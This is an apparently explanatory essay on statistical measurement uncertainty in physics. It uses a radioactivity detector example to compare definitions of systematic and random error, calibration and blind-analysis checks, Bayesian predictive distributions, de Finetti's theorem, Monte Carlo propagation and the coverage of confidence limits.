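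The efficiency error is harder to classify. It stays the same through all the sample counts, which suggests the constant class, but Colclough rejected that reasoning for errors that come from someone's random process. In his analogy, an experimenter throws a possibly loaded die 100 times to estimate its average score, and an outsider makes one of the throws. The outsider's throw is as random as the others, and nobody would treat it as an unknown constant between 1 and 6 and add worst-case limits for it. In the same way, the calibration is part of the whole experiment, even if another laboratory did it, and the chance fluctuation in its 2,500 counts is a random error that happened once. On this view, the constant errors in the example are those that every calibration would share, such as a wrong certificate.

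This conflicts with the usual practice of calling the 8 Bq systematic, but much of the disagreement is about whether the laboratory recalibrates before each repeated count. Colclough's claim that the distinction is objective holds once someone has specified what the whole experiment includes. A user who combines twenty results from this one detector still needs to know that all twenty contain the same calibration error.

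### An uncertainty or a mistake

Textbooks also disagree about whether a systematic error is a mistake or an uncertainty. Barlow (2002), in *Systematic Errors*, compares two standard definitions. Bevington's describes a mistake, a "reproducible inaccuracy introduced by faulty equipment, calibration or technique". Orear's begins with systematic effects, such as background, dead time or a counter's changing efficiency, and defines a systematic error as the uncertainty in estimating one of these effects. Barlow thinks most physicists would accept either definition on its own, despite this difference. He sides with Orear, and in his 2025 lecture he still complained that many books and websites do not.

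Barlow therefore distinguishes the effect, the uncertainty about its size, and the mistake of neglecting it. He borrows an example from Bevington, a steel rule calibrated at 15 °C and used in a warmer room. Steel expands by about 12 parts per million per degree, so at 25 °C a one-metre rule is 0.12 mm too long and its readings are too short. If the experimenter knows both temperatures and the expansion coefficient, the correction is known and no systematic error remains. An experimenter who never thinks of expansion has made a mistake of 0.12 mm. If the experimenter knows about expansion but knows the room temperature only to within 3 degrees, the correction has an uncertainty of about 0.04 mm, and only this uncertainty is a systematic error in Orear's sense.

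Barlow also gives the example of a data-processing program that drops every digit after the decimal point. The errors then range from −1 to 0 and average about −0.5, so in Colclough's scheme they are random about a non-zero mean. Barlow calls this a mistake, because he classifies errors by whether the analyst has allowed for them, while Colclough classifies them by how they behave. By Barlow's usage, the misplaced sample that produced 432 Bq at the second laboratory was a systematic mistake, which the stated 2.5 Bq could not have included.

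When analysts vary a quantity by its known uncertainty to evaluate its effect on the result, the shift belongs in the systematic uncertainty. Repeating the analysis with a change that should make no difference is a check for mistakes. Barlow objects to the common habit of adding the small shifts from successful checks to the systematic uncertainty, partly because it penalises careful analysts, whose uncertainty grows with every check.

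When a check fails, the size of the discrepancy is a poor guide to the size of the mistake. Barlow imagines an instrument whose true response is *y* = *x* + 0.3*x*², which a physicist calibrates by fitting a straight line between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, with a slope of 1.3. As a check, the physicist fits the lower and upper halves separately and finds slopes of 1.15 and 1.45. The physicist should then recognize that the response is curved, rather than quote the slope as 1.3 ± 0.15. That uncertainty would be too pessimistic within the calibrated range, where the line is never wrong by more than about 0.05, and far too optimistic at *x* = 5, where the line gives 6.45 and the true value is 12.5.

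### How far data can help

*Definition and Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in High Energy Physics and Astrophysics* (Sinervo, 2003) classifies systematic uncertainties by their source, and the classes differ in how much more data can reduce them. Two of its three examples come from one measurement, in which the CDF experiment at Fermilab determined how readily collisions between protons and antiprotons produce W bosons. CDF counted about 38,000 candidate events, subtracted the estimated background, and divided by the intensity of the beams and by the acceptance, the fraction of W bosons that the apparatus and the selection rules catch. The result was 2.64 nanobarns, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.01 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.18.

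Class 1 contains the uncertainties that an auxiliary measurement can constrain. CDF could measure its acceptance with Z bosons, related particles identified by their decay into two electrons. The main uncertainty in the acceptance came from the limited number of Z bosons, so it falls as the experiment collects more of them. The uncertainty in the efficiency of the laboratory's detector also belongs to Class 1. Sinervo recommends treating and quoting such uncertainties as statistical.

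CDF's estimate of its background illustrates class 2, which covers doubtful assumptions in the measurement and poorly understood features of the data. Ordinary collisions sometimes imitate a W boson by producing something that looks like an electron. This false electron usually has other particles close by, and little energy is missing from the event, whereas a real W boson's decay releases a neutrino that carries away energy undetected. The experimenters measured the ratio of isolated to non-isolated electrons in events with little missing energy and applied it to events with a lot of missing energy. This method works only if isolation and missing energy are uncorrelated in the background, and even a small correlation would bias the estimate. By shifting the boundary between isolated and non-isolated, the team arrived at 1,344 background events, with a statistical uncertainty of 82 and a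 systematic uncertainty of 672. Ten times the data would reduce the statistical uncertainty to about 26 but would not make the assumption any safer. The laboratory makes a comparable assumption when it treats its sample and its reference source as being the same distance from the detector.

Class 3 uncertainties come from the theory used to interpret the data. Sinervo's example is Boomerang, an experiment that mapped temperature variations in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left from the early universe. To infer quantities such as the age of the universe, the team compared the map with the predictions of 6.4 million combinations of six cosmological parameters. The results depend on the family of models and on which parameter values the team considered plausible beforehand. Even a perfect instrument would not remove that dependence. A radiocarbon laboratory has the same problem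 when it converts a carbon-14 measurement into an age, because it must know how much carbon-14 the atmosphere contained when the organism was alive.

Sinervo and Colclough agree that the uncertainty of a calibration is random when chance fluctuations limit it. Sinervo adds that class 1 uncertainties are uncorrelated between independent measurements, which makes results easy to combine. But they are uncorrelated only if each measurement has its own calibration. Two counts on the same detector have a correlation of 0.8 because they share a calibration, and a reader who saw its 8 Bq uncertainty listed as statistical might average the counts as if they were independent. Barlow's main reason for quoting systematic uncertainties separately is to let others combine results that share them.

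### Poincaré's metre and Student's chemists

The limits of repetition were familiar long before these classifications. In *Science and Hypothesis*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1905) observes that a metre bar that is too long gives numbers that are too small, and that measuring several times does not help. If an observer's reading errors are typically half a millimetre, averaging 10,000 readings will reduce their contribution to 0.005 mm, but it will not reduce the error from a bar that is 0.2 mm too long.

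Poincaré imagined a physicist and an astronomer arguing about method. The physicist believes that one good measurement is worth more than many bad ones, and so concentrates on removing systematic errors. The astronomer, whose observations have large accidental errors because of the turbulent atmosphere, replies that a handful of them will not average those errors away. In the formula above, the physicist is trying to reduce *S*² and the astronomer *s*²/*n*, and which of them is right depends on which term is larger.

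Poincaré accepted the use of averages to choose a best value. Unlike most later writers, he thought it invalid to state the probable error of the result (the range that should contain the true value half the time), because that would require certainty that no systematic error remained. A series of measurements with half the probable error of another may still be less accurate. His objection is sound if the stated figure covers only the scatter. It is weaker when a laboratory also states an allowance for its calibration, though that allowance can't cover an error that nobody suspects.

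Many errors are constant for an afternoon and different the next day. William Sealy Gosset, the Guinness brewer and statistician who published as "Student", knew this from chemical analysis. Eisenhart (1963), in *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems*, quotes his 1917 remark that he had never met a determination "which is not influenced by the date on which it is made". In "Errors of Routine Analysis" (1927), Student wrote that a chemist who wants to impress clients should do repeat analyses as close together in time as possible, because they will agree well, but one who wants to reduce the real error should spread them as widely as possible.

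Suppose that the detector's voltage settles at a slightly different level each morning and that this changes the results by about 4 Bq from day to day, as much as the counting scatter. The mean of ten counts taken on one day then has a variance from these two causes of 16/10 + 16, which gives a standard deviation of 4.2 Bq. Ten counts taken on ten different days share only the calibration, so both terms are divided by ten, and the standard deviation of the mean is √(32/10), or 1.8 Bq. The first set will still look more precise, because its counts scatter by 4 Bq and those in the second set by 5.7 Bq.

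Eisenhart, of the US National Bureau of Standards, concluded that describing a measurement process may require two levels of variation, within days and between days. The subject is still contentious in medical laboratories. Vandra (2026), in *Author’s Response to Peer Review Reports*, defends treating the variable component of systematic error as a separate, neglected quantity, while a reviewer traces the idea to the industrial statistician Walter Shewhart's work before the Second World War.

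Careful timing can also cancel a steady drift. Eisenhart describes how laboratories calibrate thermometers in a bath that they warm slowly and evenly, since holding its temperature constant is very difficult. They read each thermometer twice, at moments equally far before and after the midpoint of the session, so every thermometer's average reading corresponds to the same bath temperature. A laboratory whose detector drifts steadily could likewise count in the order sample, reference, reference, sample, so that the drift shifts both averages equally.

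### Exposing a constant error

Spreading readings over time does not reduce or reveal a constant offset. To detect one, the experimenter has to change the measurement in a way that affects the offset and the measurand differently.

Calibration reveals systematic error by measuring a known quantity in place of an unknown one. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* treats the result of a calibration as an estimate of the instrument's systematic error, together with the uncertainty of that estimate. One reference value often can't distinguish a constant error from a proportional one. Suppose a detector reports 416 Bq for a source known to be 400 Bq. The cause might be an efficiency error of 4%, which would add 32 Bq to a source of 800 Bq, or 16 Bq of contamination, which would add 16 Bq to any source. *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories* describes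 the usual solution, plotting measured against expected values and fitting a straight line. The intercept gives the constant error and the slope gives the proportional one. If sources of 0, 200, 400 and 800 Bq read 8, 212, 416 and 824 Bq, the intercept is 8 Bq and the slope is 1.02, so the detector has both kinds of error.

A laboratory can also test its calibration on materials that it did not use to calibrate. *Calling all archaeologists*, a set of guidelines for isotope measurements, recommends keeping some reference materials out of the calibration and analysing them as if they were unknown. These materials should resemble the real samples chemically, because an instrument may be accurate for one kind of material and inaccurate for another. If staff handle the check source exactly as they handle samples, the test catches errors that arise between the calibration and the measurement, including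 the misplaced sample at the second laboratory.

Reversing the apparatus can reveal some systematic errors without a standard. A builder's spirit level may have a misaligned bubble, which adds an error *b* to the true slope *T* of a shelf. Turning the level end to end reverses the sign of the slope it measures but not the sign of the error, so the two readings are *T* + *b* and −*T* + *b*. Half their difference is the slope, and half their sum is the error. Particle physicists do something similar when they reverse the direction of a magnet, which is one of the checks on Barlow's list. Positive and negative particles bend to opposite sides in a magnetic field, so a detector that is slightly more sensitive on its left could create a false excess of one charge. Reversing the magnet moves the false excess to the other charge, while a real excess stays with the same charge. The method finds only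 errors that change sign relative to the quantity being measured, so it would miss the error from a spirit level whose marks are too far apart.

A second method is useful if it depends on different assumptions. Some radioactive atoms emit a beta particle (an electron) and a gamma ray almost simultaneously, and a laboratory can then determine the activity without knowing any efficiency. It places a beta detector and a gamma detector beside the sample and also counts the coincidences, the decays that both detectors register. If the activity is *A* and the efficiencies are ε₁ and ε₂, the two detectors count at rates ε₁*A* and ε₂*A*, and coincidences occur at a rate ε₁ε₂*A*. Multiplying the two single rates and dividing by the coincidence rate gives

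(ε₁*A* × ε₂*A*) / (ε₁ε₂*A*) = *A*

Both efficiencies cancel. With efficiencies of 0.25 and 0.10 and an activity of 400 Bq, the rates are 100, 40 and 10 per second, and 100 × 40 / 10 is 400. The third rate makes the activity identifiable, so repeating the measurement now reduces the uncertainty. After one run of 100 seconds, the uncertainty is about 10.6 Bq, worse than the original method's 8.94 Bq. After a hundred runs, it is about 1.1 Bq, compared with 8.01 Bq for the original method. If the coincidence result were then 392 Bq, the laboratory would have good reason to think that its detector's efficiency is nearer 0.255 than 0.25.

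The coincidence method has its own systematic errors. It assumes that the chance of detecting the beta particle does not depend on whether the gamma detector fires, and that unrelated decays rarely coincide by accident. Contamination of the sample with the same radioactive substance would make both methods wrong, so their agreement is strong evidence only against errors they do not share.

Analysts can be a source of constant error. Suppose an earlier publication gave 390 Bq for the sample. A team that obtains 410 Bq will probably search for a forgotten correction, but a team that obtains 391 Bq probably won't. Each correction may be legitimate, but the decision about when to stop looking biases the results towards the published figure, and it does so for every team that knows that figure. In a blind analysis, a colleague or a computer adds a secret number to the result, perhaps anything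 between −40 and +40 Bq, so the team cannot tell whether a change brings the answer closer to 390 Bq. The team settles its corrections, selection rules and uncertainties, then removes the secret number and reports the result without further changes.

Blinding cannot reveal a wrong efficiency, because the hidden number shifts correct and incorrect results in the same way. It does help the other methods, because a second measurement tests the first only if the people making it were not adjusting their work to match the first result.

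## One predictive distribution for both kinds of uncertainty

So far the laboratory has inferred an activity from a count. It is easier to see how its two uncertainties combine when it predicts a count from a known activity. Suppose a standards institute supplies a sample with a certified activity of exactly 400 Bq, so that on average 40,000 of its atoms decay in 100 seconds. The laboratory wants to predict how many of these decays its detector will count. It knows the detector's efficiency only from the calibration, as 0.25 with an uncertainty of 2%.

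### Averaging over the efficiency

The calculation starts with the sampling law, the probability distribution of the count for a given efficiency. If the efficiency is ε, the count *n* has a Poisson distribution with an average of 40,000ε:

P(*n* | ε) = (40,000ε)^*n* e^(−40,000ε) / *n*!

The vertical bar means "given". The only uncertainty in this formula is aleatoric, because it takes the efficiency as known.

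The laboratory also needs a distribution for ε itself. The calibration would produce 10,000ε counts on average, and it produced 2,500. The Poisson probability of that result is proportional to ε^2,500 e^(−10,000ε). Bayes' theorem multiplies this by a prior, which describes what the laboratory believed about the efficiency before the calibration, and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. With a prior proportional to 1/ε, the result is

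p(ε) ∝ ε^2,499 e^(−10,000ε)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Statisticians call this a gamma distribution with shape 2,500 and rate 10,000. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate, 0.25. Its standard deviation is the square root of the shape divided by the rate, 0.005, which is the familiar 2%. The prior hardly matters after so many counts, since a flat one would shift the mean by only a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Cowan and Lista suggest a gamma distribution for quantities that cannot be negative. They also note that once the analyst has this distribution, the calibration count plays no further part, because the distribution already contains all its information. Some physicists object to giving a fixed efficiency any distribution at all, but the arithmetic does not depend on who is right.

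The prediction is the average of the sampling law over the distribution for the efficiency:

P(*n*) = ∫ P(*n* | ε) p(ε) dε

The predictive distribution is an average of the Poisson distributions for each possible efficiency, weighted by how strongly the calibration supports that efficiency. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, contrast this averaging with inserting the best estimate of a parameter into the sampling distribution. Inserting 0.25 would give a standard deviation of 100 and ignore the uncertainty about the efficiency.

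This particular integral has an exact solution, the negative binomial distribution:

P(*n*) = [(*n* + 2,499)! / (*n*! × 2,499!)] × (1/5)^2,500 × (4/5)^*n*

The efficiency has disappeared from the formula because, whatever its value, the sample should give four counts for every one from the reference source. If someone shuffled the counts from both sources together, each would have a 4/5 chance of coming from the sample. The formula is the probability of drawing *n* sample counts before the 2,500th count from the reference source.

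### The law of total variance

The predictive distribution has a mean of 10,000. To find its variance, split the distance of a count from 10,000 into two parts:

*n* − 10,000 = (*n* − 40,000ε) + (40,000ε − 10,000)

The bracket (*n* − 40,000ε) is the chance fluctuation of the count around its average at that efficiency, and (40,000ε − 10,000) is the distance of that average from the overall mean. Squaring the sum gives the squares of the two brackets and twice their product. The product averages to zero, because at any fixed efficiency the chance fluctuation averages to zero while the other bracket stays constant. Only the squares remain:

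variance of *n* = average over ε of the variance of *n* given ε + variance over ε of the average of *n* given ε

This is the law of total variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric term, the scatter that would remain if the laboratory knew the efficiency exactly. A Poisson variance equals its mean, so this term is the average of 40,000ε, which is 10,000. The variance of the averages is the epistemic term, 40,000² × 0.005², or 40,000. The total variance is 50,000, so the standard deviation is 224, compared with 100 from the aleatoric term alone. The probability of a count more than 300 away from 10,000 would be about 0.3% if the efficiency were exactly 0.25, but it is about 18% under the predictive distribution.

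The law is an identity about averages, so it holds whatever the distribution of ε represents. *Maximum-likelihood regression with systematic errors for astronomy and the physical sciences* (Bonamente, Chen and Zimmerman, 2024) traces the mixture of a Poisson law with a gamma distribution to Major Greenwood and Udny Yule in 1920. They were studying repeated accidents and illnesses, and their gamma distribution described real differences between people, such as how accident-prone they were. The laboratory has only one detector with one efficiency, so its gamma distribution describes incomplete knowledge of that efficiency.

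If the efficiency instead took a new random value before every run, drawn from the same gamma distribution, the prediction for a single count would be the same negative binomial. But the full variance of 50,000 would then appear as scatter between runs. The predictive distribution of one count therefore doesn't show how much of its width is aleatoric. To determine that, the laboratory needs the joint predictive distribution of at least two counts.

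### Several runs on one detector

The counts from two runs on the same detector are independent given the efficiency, because the decays in one run do not influence those in the other. But for someone who doesn't know the efficiency, a high count in one run suggests a high efficiency, which raises the prediction for the other run. The epistemic term is common to both counts, so their correlation is 40,000/50,000 = 0.8, the same as for two measured activities. If the efficiency changed at random before every run, the correlation would be zero.

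The correlation lets the laboratory learn from its first run. Bayes' theorem adds the new count to the shape of the gamma distribution, as if the run had been another calibration. If the first run gives 10,000, the uncertainty of the long-run average count falls from 200 to 89. With the scatter of 100, the prediction for the next count then has a standard deviation of √(10,000 + 8,000), or 134. If the first run gives 10,200 instead, the prediction moves to 10,160, which is 0.8 of the way from 10,000 to 10,200.

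After *m* runs that average 10,000 counts, the epistemic variance is 10,000/(*m* + 0.25). The 0.25 accounts for the calibration, whose 2,500 counts are equivalent to a quarter of a run.

| Earlier runs | Uncertainty in the long-run average | Scatter of a single count | Standard deviation of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 224 |
| 1 | 89 | 100 | 134 |
| 10 | 31 | 100 | 105 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 100.5 |

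After 100 runs, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is almost gone. The laboratory also knows the efficiency to about 0.1%, because the certified sample has served as a very long calibration.

Without the certificate, the laboratory has to measure the activity again. Predicting the next count requires only the product of efficiency and activity, which the runs still determine. Even if the staff began with no idea of the activity, they could predict the second count to within about 141 after a first run of 10,000 counts. After 100 runs, they could predict the next count to within 100.5, nearly as well as before, but the activity would still be uncertain by 8 Bq.

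The same ignorance therefore affects some predictions much more than others. If the laboratory measured this sample on a second detector with an efficiency known to be exactly 0.25, it could predict the count only as 10,000 ± 224. On its own detector, an error in the efficiency cancels an opposite error in the activity, so the laboratory can predict the next count almost as precisely as chance allows. How much of an uncertainty is epistemic depends on what the laboratory is trying to predict or estimate.

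### De Finetti's theorem

The calculation started from an unknown efficiency and derived the correlation between runs. In *La prévision*, Bruno de Finetti (1937) worked in the opposite direction, starting from a person's beliefs about a series of observations and showing when those beliefs amount to uncertainty about an underlying frequency.

His starting point was exchangeability. A person regards a series as exchangeable if its order carries no information, so that 9,930 followed by 10,110 is exactly as probable as 10,110 followed by 9,930. The simplest case is a series of successes and failures that could continue for ever, such as whether each run exceeds 10,000 counts. De Finetti proved that if such a series is exchangeable, the probability of any particular sequence with *k* successes in *n* trials has the form

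P(sequence) = ∫ θ^*k* (1 − θ)^(*n*−*k*) π(θ) dθ

The expression θ^*k* (1 − θ)^(*n*−*k*) is the probability of the sequence when each trial independently succeeds with probability θ, and π(θ) is a distribution over the values of θ. The theorem averages this probability over π, just as the detector calculation averaged a sampling law over an unknown. As *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains, the theorem also implies that the observed frequency of successes converges to a limit with probability one, and π is the person's distribution for that limit. The person's uncertainty about the limit is epistemic, and the scatter of individual results around it is aleatoric.

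*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) compares a fair coin, where tossing gives no information about the coin, with a coin about which a single toss is informative. In an extreme case, the second coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both coins then have a one-half chance of heads on the first toss and, with heads scored as 1 and tails as 0, a variance of 1/4. By the law of total variance, this variance is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the second coin, where one toss removes it completely.

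For counts, exchangeability implies only that the series is a mixture of independent draws from some distribution. To get a mixture of Poisson distributions, the laboratory must also judge that, given the total over several equal runs, each counted event was equally likely to have fallen in any of the runs, independently of the others. The polonium experiment of Rutherford and his colleagues in effect tested this kind of judgement.

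Fortini and Petrone stress that the theorem concerns information and does not describe a physical mechanism. Their example is an urn with an unknown mixture of balls. The person drawing from it reasons as if someone had picked the composition at random, although it was fixed all along. Likewise, nobody drew the detector's efficiency from a gamma distribution. On their account, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about missing observations. Anyone who had seen the whole infinite series would know the limit and have no epistemic uncertainty left.

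That account fits the next count well but not the activity. The missing observations that would determine the activity belong to a different series, such as further calibrations. De Finetti's theorem therefore covers only the epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind could remove, not systematic error.

De Finetti concluded that probability does not exist outside people's minds. *It's all in your head* (2026) similarly argues that probabilities always express a rational degree of belief, even when the uncertainty comes from chance. This conclusion does not follow from the theorem. A physicist who thinks that an atom has an objective chance of decaying can treat θ as a property of the atom and π as ignorance about it, and will calculate the same numbers.

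*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* credits the theorem with solving the problem of induction, David Hume's question of why the future should resemble the past. As the series grows, a person's belief about the limiting frequency concentrates, under mild conditions, around the observed frequency. But this depends on the judgement that the series is exchangeable, which can be mistaken. For example, if a detector's electronics warm up over six days, the order of the counts carries a good deal of information. The series must also be able to continue indefinitely. If someone draws two balls without replacement from an urn that holds one white and one black ball, the order is uninformative, but the second ball is always the opposite colour to the first. No mixture over θ can reproduce that, because a shared unknown can only make results resemble each other.

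### Quadrature and Monte Carlo propagation

Laboratories seldom solve the integral for a predictive distribution exactly. JCGM describes two main ways to approximate it. One is the law of propagation of uncertainty, which replaces the formula for the measurand with a straight-line approximation. Here, the activity is the count divided by 100 times the efficiency. For small changes, the percentage change in the activity is the percentage change in the count minus the percentage change in the efficiency. Adding the 1% and 2% uncertainties in quadrature then gives the usual 8.94 Bq. This applies the law of total variance to the straight-line approximation, with 4 Bq as the aleatoric term and 8 Bq as the epistemic term.

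The Monte Carlo method uses the exact formula and the full distributions. A computer draws an efficiency from its gamma distribution and a long-run average count from the gamma distribution implied by the 10,000 sample counts. It then divides the count by the efficiency and by 100 seconds to obtain a possible activity. After a million repetitions, the spread of the results is the combined uncertainty. In this example, the mean (400.2 Bq) and standard deviation (8.95 Bq) can also be calculated by algebra. JCGM recommends using Monte Carlo results to check quadrature in any doubtful case, and here the two agree to about 0.1%.

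Quadrature and Monte Carlo disagree when the calibration is poor. Suppose the reference source had been a hundred times weaker and had produced only 25 counts, so that the efficiency was uncertain by 20%. Quadrature would give an activity of 400 ± 80 Bq, or a 95% interval of about 240 to 560 Bq, while Monte Carlo would give about 280 to 620 Bq. The activity is inversely proportional to the efficiency, so an efficiency 40% below the estimate would raise the activity by 267 Bq, but one 40% above it would lower the activity by only 114 Bq. Quadrature makes the interval symmetrical, which puts both ends too low.

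Monte Carlo results are only as good as their input distributions. A normal distribution for the efficiency, cut off at zero, still gives a little probability to efficiencies arbitrarily close to zero, which give enormous activities. With a 2% uncertainty this is harmless, because zero is 50 standard deviations away. With a 30% uncertainty, zero is just over three standard deviations away, and the simulated standard deviation would keep growing with more repetitions.

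Simulations can also go wrong by drawing the efficiency too often. To simulate the average of 100 runs on one detector, the program should draw the efficiency once and use it for all 100. Drawing a new efficiency for each run treats the shared error as independent from run to run and makes the reported uncertainty about nine times too small.

### Upper limits with an uncertain efficiency

Particle physicists met the same problem when they searched for decays that are very rare, if they happen at all. Suppose a detector finds no events and there is no background. If the expected number of events were 2.3, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−2.3), or 10%. Physicists therefore exclude expected numbers above 2.3 at 90% confidence, and divide by the efficiency to get a limit on the decay rate. In *Incorporating systematic uncertainties into an upper limit*, Cousins and Highland (1992) asked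 how this limit should change when the efficiency is uncertain.

Their answer was to average the Poisson probability over the efficiency. Let *s* be the expected number of events if the efficiency estimate is correct, and let *r* be the relative uncertainty of that estimate. If the efficiency has a normal distribution, the averaged chance of seeing no events is

P(0) = e^(−*s* + *s*²*r*²/2)

Setting this equal to 10% gives the new limit. If the efficiency is uncertain by 20%, the limit rises by 5%, from 2.30 to 2.42. Assuming instead that the true efficiency is one standard deviation below the estimate would raise it by 25%, to 2.88. The averaged limit rises much less because the efficiency is equally likely to be higher than the estimate, and a higher efficiency would make an empty detector stronger evidence that the decay is rare.

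The limit depends somewhat on how one describes the uncertainty in the efficiency. *A Calculator for Confidence Intervals* compares three descriptions for an experiment with three observed events and a 30% uncertainty in the acceptance. At the same confidence level, they give limits of 4.86, 5.00 and 5.22. The differences are small, but larger than the precision with which physicists normally quote limits.

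### Coverage

The coverage of a confidence interval or limit is the fraction of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, and a 90% method should achieve 90%. Cousins and Highland combined this idea with an average over degrees of belief about the efficiency, so it was not obvious whether their limits had the stated coverage.

How often the reported interval contains the true activity depends on whether the laboratory repeats the calibration or only the counting. Suppose it keeps one calibration, counts its uncertified sample repeatedly, and reports each result with an uncertainty of ± 8.94 Bq. If the calibration is exactly right, about 97% of the intervals will contain the true activity. If the calibration makes every result 8 Bq too high, 59% will, and if it makes them 16 Bq too high, only 4% will. The coverage is 68% only when averaged over all the calibrations that the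 laboratory might have performed.

Conrad, Botner and colleagues, in *Coverage Of Confidence Intervals For Poisson Statistics In Presence Of Systematic Uncertainties*, considered three ways of repeating an experiment to test an extended version of the Cousins–Highland method. When they held the true efficiency at its estimated value and repeated only the count, the intervals contained the true value too often. When they drew a new true efficiency for every repetition, the method added no excess coverage, because the simulation and the intervals then rested on the same assumption. They point out that this would mean rebuilding the detector each time in practice. It is more realistic to keep one detector with one true efficiency and repeat the calibration. In their preliminary tests of that case, with a 40% uncertainty in the efficiency, nominal 90% intervals had about 94% coverage.

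Tegenfeldt and Conrad, in *On Bayesian Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Calculation*, then studied the realistic case systematically. For efficiency uncertainties of up to 40%, they found that coverage exceeded the nominal 90% by 2 to 4 percentage points. Some of this excess would occur even if the efficiency were known perfectly, because counts are whole numbers and an interval usually cannot have exactly 90% coverage. The method is therefore slightly conservative for ordinary limits.

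The method can fail badly in the other direction when physicists claim a discovery. They state such claims in standard deviations, or sigmas. Five sigmas means that background alone would produce a count at least that large about once in 3.5 million experiments. In *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker examined a search with an expected background of 100 counts, estimated from an equally large control region with no signal. When they described the uncertainty in the background with a normal distribution and averaged over it, a claimed five sigmas was really 4.2. Background alone would produce such a claim about once in 75,000 experiments, almost fifty times as often as stated. With the profile likelihood, which fits the background instead of averaging over it, a claimed five sigmas was really 4.99.

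The tail of the distribution matters a great deal. Cousins and colleagues list a search that found 200 counts against an estimated background of 100 ± 31.6. The physicists estimated that background from 10 counts in a control region a tenth as sensitive as the search region.

| Treatment of the background | Significance | Chance that background alone gives 200 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore its uncertainty | 8.76 sigmas | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
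| Add variances in quadrature | 3.02 sigmas | 1 in 800 |
| Average over a normal distribution | 2.90 sigmas | 1 in 500 |
| Average over a gamma distribution | 2.20 sigmas | 1 in 70 |

Quadrature gives the excess less than a tenth of the probability that the gamma average does. Ten counts are weak evidence against a true background well above 100. The probability that the background exceeds 170 is about 1.3% with the normal distribution, but 4.9% with the gamma distribution that the 10 counts support. Cousins and colleagues warn that, as a rough guide, the normal distribution gives unreliable answers when the number of sigmas approaches the background divided by its uncertainty. Here that ratio is 3.2, so neither 2.90 nor 3.02 sigma is very reliable.

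With a flat prior for the background, the gamma average also gives exactly the same probability as a standard test that uses no prior, a result Cousins and colleagues describe as remarkable. The match follows from taking the 210 counts in random order. If there is no signal, each count has a 10/11 chance of lying in the search region. The averaged probability is the chance of drawing at least 200 search-region counts before the 11th control count. That happens exactly when the first 210 draws include no more than 10 control counts, which is the event whose probability the standard test calculates. In this problem, a test based on the average therefore reports a false signal no more often than its stated rate, although for small counts it is too cautious. The agreement depends on the control data being Poisson counts. There is no such identity when the background estimate comes from theory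 or judgement, and Cousins and colleagues advise checking the coverage by simulation in each case.

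## Whether a constant error can have a probability distribution

The predictions for the certified sample relied on a gamma distribution for the detector's efficiency, although the detector has only one efficiency. The objection to this step has two premises:

1. A probability distribution describes how often each value occurs in a population of repeated measurements.
2. A constant error takes the same value in every repetition.

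It follows that a constant error has no distribution, and so no standard deviation to combine with the 4 Bq from counting. Even if it has a distribution with all its probability at a single unknown value, the standard deviation of that distribution is zero, so quadrature would give an uncertainty of 4 Bq for the activity and leave out the calibration. Anyone who combines the 4 Bq with the 8 Bq therefore has to reject one of the argument's premises.

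### Repeating more of the experiment

Whether an error is constant depends on what the experimenter repeats. If the calibration counts as part of the experiment, as Colclough argued, the 8 Bq is the standard deviation of a population of possible calibrations, and the laboratory may combine it with the 4 Bq without mentioning degrees of belief.

He applied the same reasoning to instruments. A barometer may have a zero error, a fixed amount by which all its readings are too high or too low. A laboratory that buys one barometer cannot change its zero error, but the purchase drew that error from a population, though it is less clear which one. In his example, British barometers in general are very rarely wrong by more than 30 pascals, and those of the laboratory's chosen design by no more than 10. If the error belonged equally to both populations, its standard deviation would seem to depend on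 an arbitrary choice between them. Colclough replied that the experimenter may use the population with the smallest errors, as long as the purchase sampled it at random.

This reasoning does not apply to the average error of the population. If a flaw in the design makes these barometers read 5 pascals too high on average, a second barometer of the same design would have a different individual error, but the average would stay the same. Similarly, all laboratories that use the same simplified theory to correct for some effect share that theory's error. No ordinary repetition of the experiment would change these errors, so the premise of constancy holds for them.

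The alternative is to deny that a distribution always describes frequencies. If a probability can express a degree of belief, a distribution can describe what somebody knows about a constant, and the constant need not vary. This is consistent with the mathematics of probability, but the numbers have to come from elsewhere. The numbers for the efficiency come from the calibration count, while those for a design flaw that nobody has measured have to come from judgement. Most of the dispute is about cases of the second kind.

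### The orthodox and randomatic theories

Colclough, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, named two theories of error. On the "orthodox" theory, random and systematic errors are objectively different, and experimenters should keep them separate when combining uncertainties. On the "randomatic" theory, the difference is either a convention or irrelevant to the calculation, and experimenters should treat every error like a random one.

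The two theories give different totals. Suppose two constant errors can each be as large as *a* in either direction. An orthodox experimenter adds the limits and reports 2*a*, because both errors might have the same sign. A randomatic experimenter who treats the errors as normally distributed, with *a* as the limit at some high level of confidence, adds the limits in quadrature and reports 1.41*a*. If both errors are close to their upper limits, the true value will fall outside the smaller range in virtually every repetition.

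Colclough preferred direct addition because he wanted an uncertainty to be the largest possible or conceivable error in one fully specified experiment, whereas a standard deviation measures the typical size of an error. When different laboratories repeat an experiment, he wanted their ranges nearly always to overlap and to contain the true value, since otherwise nobody could judge whether two results conflict.

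For results with both kinds of error, he proposed a worst-case calculation. In the detector example, suppose the reference source's certificate could be wrong by up to 1% and the sample's position could change the efficiency by up to 1.5%. These constant errors could shift the activity by up to 4 Bq and 6 Bq, or 10 Bq together. The random part, which for him includes the calibration scatter, has a standard deviation of 8.94 Bq. He would set the constant errors at their upper limit and find the value that the total error would exceed only 2.5% of the time, which is 10 + 1.96 × 8.94, or 27.5 Bq. The lower limit gives −27.5 Bq in the same way, so the laboratory would report 400 ± 27.5 Bq.

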